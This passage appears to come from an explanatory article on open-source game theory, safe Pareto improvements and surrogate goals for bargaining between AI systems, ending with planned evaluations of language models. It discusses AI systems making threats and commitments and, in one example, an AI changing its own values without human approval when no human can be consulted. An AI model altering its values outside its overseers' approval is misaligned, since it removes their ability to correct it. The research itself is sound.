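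The disagreement continued in 2026. Some argued that capable agents would give in just rarely enough to make threats pointless. Others repeated that a threat that is pointless against a known policy may still look worthwhile to someone who committed before knowing the policy. For example, two AI systems might each be able to lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs a day to verify what the other has done, both could lock in their demands on the same day. Some researchers therefore now work less on finding the right demand and more on safe Pareto improvements, which would make such a clash less harmful whatever each side had demanded.

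## Programs that commit by reading each other's code

Alice had to predict whether Bob would pay, and refusing was bad for him only because she might threaten him anyway. Suppose instead that each of them hands the decision to a computer program, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. Neither side then has to guess what the other has committed to. Game theorists call the study of such games open-source game theory, after software whose code anyone can inspect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count company bylaws and constitutions as programs, provided the other side can read them.

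### A program that cooperates with its copy

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

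In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let the players submit programs instead of choosing directly. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists three works that described this program before Tennenholtz's paper, the first in 1984.

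A makes a promise by submitting the program. Once B's program is sure to cooperate, A would rather defect and get 4, but A has already left the decision to the program. Defecting against every other program is not a threat, because a player in the prisoner's dilemma prefers to defect anyway.

A program that compares another program's code with its own needs access to its own code. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would need to contain a copy too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions two solutions. The rules can give each program its own code as well as its opponent's, or the players can write quines, which are programs that reproduce their own code.

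A more serious weakness is that the programs must match exactly. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, they defect against each other. An extra space would have the same effect. Two players who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently and get 1 each. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a player facing a program that always defects can't do better than to defect.

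### Programs that look for cooperation

Later programs try to determine what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as its rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

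Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates.

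The first FairBots could search forever, which no real computer can do. The 2016 work on bounded agents extended Löb's theorem to searches of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough. They checked their results about such programs with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, but some of those results still depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

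A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it, but if each program ran the other, neither would ever finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what it does. If ε is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright instead of starting another. The chain ends after about 20 levels on average, and every level above the last copies its cooperation. A program that always defects gets 4 against this program one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.15 instead of 3.

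This works less well with three players. Each program has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 5 per cent, this average is 1.9, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at each level and the programs may never finish.

### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

Ehud Kalai and Adam Kalai, who proposed the CoCo value, had proved a more general result with two colleagues in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). If two players can make their commitments depend on each other's, they can reach any possible pair of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least the payoff it could secure whatever the other does.

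In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates one third of the time if B submits one particular program, and always defects otherwise. B submits that program, which always cooperates with A's program and defects against any other. A then averages about 3.67 and B averages 1. B can't gain by submitting something else, because A's program would defect and B would get at most 1. The same construction works with the roles reversed and for every division in between, including 3 each.

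The theorem therefore explains how players could cooperate but not how they would share the gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the players might have to agree on what would happen without an agreement before they could agree on one division. If A submits the program that gets 3.67 and B submits its mirror image, neither program recognises the other and both defect, a deadlock like the one between General Electric and its unions.

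Reading the other side's code can also make threats safer to make. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if the two sides disagree. Someone using this program therefore never makes an extreme demand that the opponent would refuse.

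Two programs can still clash if each demands 60 per cent of a resource. Their owners could write them to back down when the demands are incompatible, but the other side can exploit a program that backs down. This is the trade-off that critics of updatelessness described.

DiGiovanni's model also drops the usual assumption that both sides choose their programs at the same time. Before bargaining, each side can commit in stages, spend time thinking, or open and close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments. Alice might close her channel until her program is ready, to show Bob that he can't influence her by committing first, and Bob might do the same. The model doesn't require their programs to form an equilibrium.

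### Language models as readers of code

Many AI systems are hard for an opponent to read. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and an opponent who has them still can't tell what the network will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, avoided this problem by having language models write their strategies as ordinary code. A model reads its opponent's program, writes a reply, and then revises that reply using game scores and the results of software tests.

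A language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, so it doesn't need an exact match. But it only estimates what a program will do, whereas FairBot relies on a proof. An opponent could write code that misleads the model.

Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and a task called Level-Based Foraging, in which agents on a grid have to work together. These are mainly tests of coordination, so we learn little from them about how the models would divide a surplus or respond to a threat. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) with first using language models in this way. That paper's experiments mostly used small games that fit in a payoff table.

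In practice, a player may know only part of the other's program, perhaps from asking it questions or knowing which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program probabilities for which program it was facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful programs spread. The programs in these experiments came from a fixed list, so the results partly depend on which programs were on it.

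### Surrogate goals

If readable code can't settle who gets what, the parties can still try to make disagreement less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained before. The idea began with surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld was then at the Center, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

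Alice's button shows how a surrogate goal works. Pressing it costs her $500 and destroys Bob's $10,000, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Suppose an automated agent acts for Bob and gives in to such threats 60 per cent of the time. Before Alice makes a threat, Bob redesigns the agent to try to prevent something that doesn't matter to him, such as a meaningless word appearing in a newspaper notice. Printing the notice would cost Alice $490. The agent gives in to a threat to print it exactly as often as to a threat to press the button.

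| Alice threatens to | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | $400 | $4,600 |
| Print the notice | $404 | $600 |

Alice slightly prefers to threaten the notice, because a failed threat costs her $10 less. Bob pays her as often as before, but when his agent refuses, he loses nothing. If the agent gave in much less often to threats about the notice, Alice would go back to threatening the button. If it gave in more often, Bob would pay more than he needed to.

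Bob can't get the same result by handling the threats himself. He doesn't care about the notice, so he would always refuse to pay, and Alice would know this. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the agent only has to concede to both kinds of threat equally often, which doesn't require a whole new set of values. If Alice doubts that it will concede equally often, Bob can compensate her for the risk by choosing a surrogate that costs her less.

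Both sides can also agree to soften any conflict that follows failed bargaining. They could keep their original demands but honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent. In another example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a half share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if they clash, each will try to seize control without using the device.

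### Chicken with a smaller crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work through a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1.

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 and rejects the coin toss. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to claim that he does.

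The example gives player 2 another option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so conceding should never happen in ordinary play. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can use transfers to share it.

They do so with a token game, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers at once. The words matter only because the players have already committed to particular actions and payments for each combination. In the table, player 1's word and payoff come first.

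| Words written | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

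In the first row, mutual daring gives each player an average of 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2, instead of −9. Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, which raises every payoff below 5 and leaves 5 unchanged.

Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the players' incentives stay the same. In both games, a player should dare only if the chance that the other will swerve is above five in six. If the players treat the two games alike, each outcome is as likely as before, and neither player is worse off in any of them. A player would gain something unless they were already certain of getting 5.

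The players could remove the remaining risk of a crash by agreeing to swerve whenever both wrote "dare", which would give them 3 each. But writing "dare" would then never be worse than writing "swerve", so both would write it. A player who had expected the other to swerve in the original game would now expect 3 instead of 5, and would reject the change.

Without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash already gives the players a total of 6, the most they can get, so transfers alone can't produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside bettor. The players promise always to swerve in reality and, if both write "dare", to pay the bettor 24. They would then have 6 − 24 = −18 between them, or −9 each, as if they had crashed. In the other cases, payments between the players reproduce the original payoffs.

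The bettor pays for this promise in advance. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players split this sum and keep it whatever happens. Before the sale, they must not commit to what they will write, because committing to dare more often would raise the price.

Players can also use transfers to make threats. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes another game of Chicken. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If only player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. If they crash, each gets −10. Player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 if only player 1 swerves. Swerving when player 2 goes straight would now leave player 1 with −19, so going straight is always better for player 1, and player 2 has to swerve.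 As with the house buyer's forfeit, player 1 doesn't have to pay if the threat works. Player 1's payoff rises from 1 to 2, while the players' total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

Geffner and colleagues propose that players promise transfers only in small steps and continue only if everyone consents. In their example, an outcome that nobody would otherwise choose gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of −3. Player 1 adds a promise of 1 in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player breaks the pattern, they stop adding promises and go back to an equilibrium where both get nothing. No single step is large enough to remove that equilibrium, so neither player gains by deviating.

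### How often safe improvements exist

To find out how common these opportunities are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The last two columns of the table show how often only one player could gain, and how often both could gain but preferred different improvements.

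| Method | A safe improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Players prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| One agreed outcome with transfers | 10.1% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game, players can destroy some of their own payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Token game with transfers | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Adding transfers to token games makes safe improvements about five times as common, but the proportion of games where both players can gain rises only from about 8 to 13 per cent. In most of the additional games, only one player gains. The other has no reason of its own to take part and might refuse unless it gets a share of the gain, which would start another round of bargaining.

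Random games are a poor guide to how often safe improvements exist in real disputes, because the payoffs in real disputes follow patterns. Ordinary Chicken, for example, has no safe improvement with transfers alone. The comparison between methods is more useful, since all of them were tested on the same games. It also shows a drawback of transfers, which give the players more ways to share a gain and therefore more to disagree about.

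### When both sides would agree

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off, provided they bargain as they would have without it. But a party that expects disagreement to be less harmful may bargain differently. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. A thinks B is equally likely to demand 40 or 60. If A demands 40, it always gets 40. If A demands 60, it gets 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 30. A therefore demands 40.

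Now suppose they agree that, if their demands clash, each will get what it would have got by giving in to the other. If A demands 60, it gets 60 when B demands 40 and 40 when B demands 60, for an average of 50. A therefore raises its demand to 60. When B also demands 60, B now gets 40 instead of 60. The agreement was supposed to be safe, but it has made B worse off by leading A to raise its demand.

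B should therefore take part only if A's demand is the same as it would have been if B had refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. Some researchers also want a stricter condition, which the Center calls foreknowledge independence: A's demand must be the same as if A had known beforehand that B would refuse. If A demands 60 from everyone because it expects most of them to accept the agreement, but would have demanded only 50 from someone it knew would refuse, it meets the first condition but not the second. Its higher demand makes a real conflict with people who refuse more likely.

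In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which each party would choose to take part. According to the Center's summary, neither party then does worse than if it had fully given in to the other's demand. For example, if two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource, each still gets at least 40 per cent, so at most a fifth of the resource is lost.

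If a fallback is no better for the other side than giving in, that side gains nothing by deliberately provoking a clash with a demand it knows about. But in the example, A gained by asking for more without knowing B's demand, so participation independence is needed as well. The parties may also want different fallbacks. If each names a set of fallbacks it would accept, they can choose one that appears in both sets.

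The result depends on several other assumptions:

- **Timing.** The parties commit independently of each other. DiGiovanni's unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives without this, but he has not yet checked it carefully.
- **Verification.** Each party can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Otherwise B couldn't tell whether A had raised its demand because B took part.
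- **Outsiders.** Parties who take part don't expect those who refuse to bargain harder against them. The argument for this is that bargaining harder would disqualify an outsider from the fallback. However, an outsider might notice only that a party uses such agreements, take this as a sign of weakness and demand more.

These assumptions are demanding, especially the one about verification. Surrogate goals might require less verification, because Alice could check the change to the goals of Bob's agent without knowing what it would have done in every other case. The Center lists this as a question for research.

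### Commitments that come too early

One side may already have bound itself in a way that rules out a safe improvement. If Alice has connected her button to a machine that only a payment can stop, Bob can no longer persuade her to threaten the newspaper notice instead. The pressure to commit first makes such commitments more likely.

The order of Bob's own decisions matters too. If he fixes a policy for answering threats after learning that Alice will threaten only the notice, he has nothing to lose by refusing every time. Alice can foresee this and return to the button. But if he first gives his agent the surrogate goal and then lets the agent set the policy, the agent has something to lose by refusing. The Center therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if they come before other bargaining commitments.

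AI developers might rule out surrogate goals by accident. In one of the Center's examples, a company sensibly forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any human. This exception would need care, since an AI might misjudge when it applies.

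### The justification gap

Oesterheld has acknowledged a gap in the argument for safe Pareto improvements. The basic argument shows that a change is better for everyone than some default way of bargaining, but not that it is better than everything else the parties could do.

In the newspaper notice example, Bob's default agent gives in 60 per cent of the time. The surrogate goal reduces his average loss from $4,600 to $600, but if Alice predicts well, he might lose even less with an agent that never pays. An agent with the surrogate goal does better than the default, but that gives Bob no reason to prefer it to one that never pays. A player of Chicken could likewise try to bind itself to daring instead of joining the token game.

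DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to close the gap by looking for changes that improve on any program the parties might have chosen. If Bob prefers an agent that never pays, he can still give it the surrogate goal. If Alice then threatens him by mistake, she has reason to print the notice instead of destroying his money. This seems like the right approach because the improvement no longer depends on guessing the default correctly, but it still requires conditions under which both sides would agree.

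### Testing current AI systems

The Center published its research agenda in April 2026, after a workshop in February on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements more likely. It thinks advanced AI systems would probably use these improvements without any special effort. But it worries that AI systems or their developers might first make commitments that rule the improvements out. In its view, even a small chance of this matters if the resulting conflict could be catastrophic.

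One part of the agenda tests whether current models recommend or make such commitments. A model fails if it endorses an irreversible demand without considering safer alternatives, or if it doesn't suggest a safe improvement where one is clearly advisable. Other tests look for errors in reasoning, overconfidence about questions that experts still dispute, and failure to gather information before a major decision. The Center plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a more detailed plan and roughly describes what should count as an unambiguous failure.

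The evidence so far is thin. The agenda gives only anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the center has since posted a brief report on its first evaluations and begun building a benchmark, but very limited staff capacity is holding the work back.

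The Center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and isn't sure how well results from current models will apply to future ones. Training models to avoid these failures could also backfire if it made them delay commitments that would support a safe improvement, such as adopting a surrogate goal before bargaining begins.
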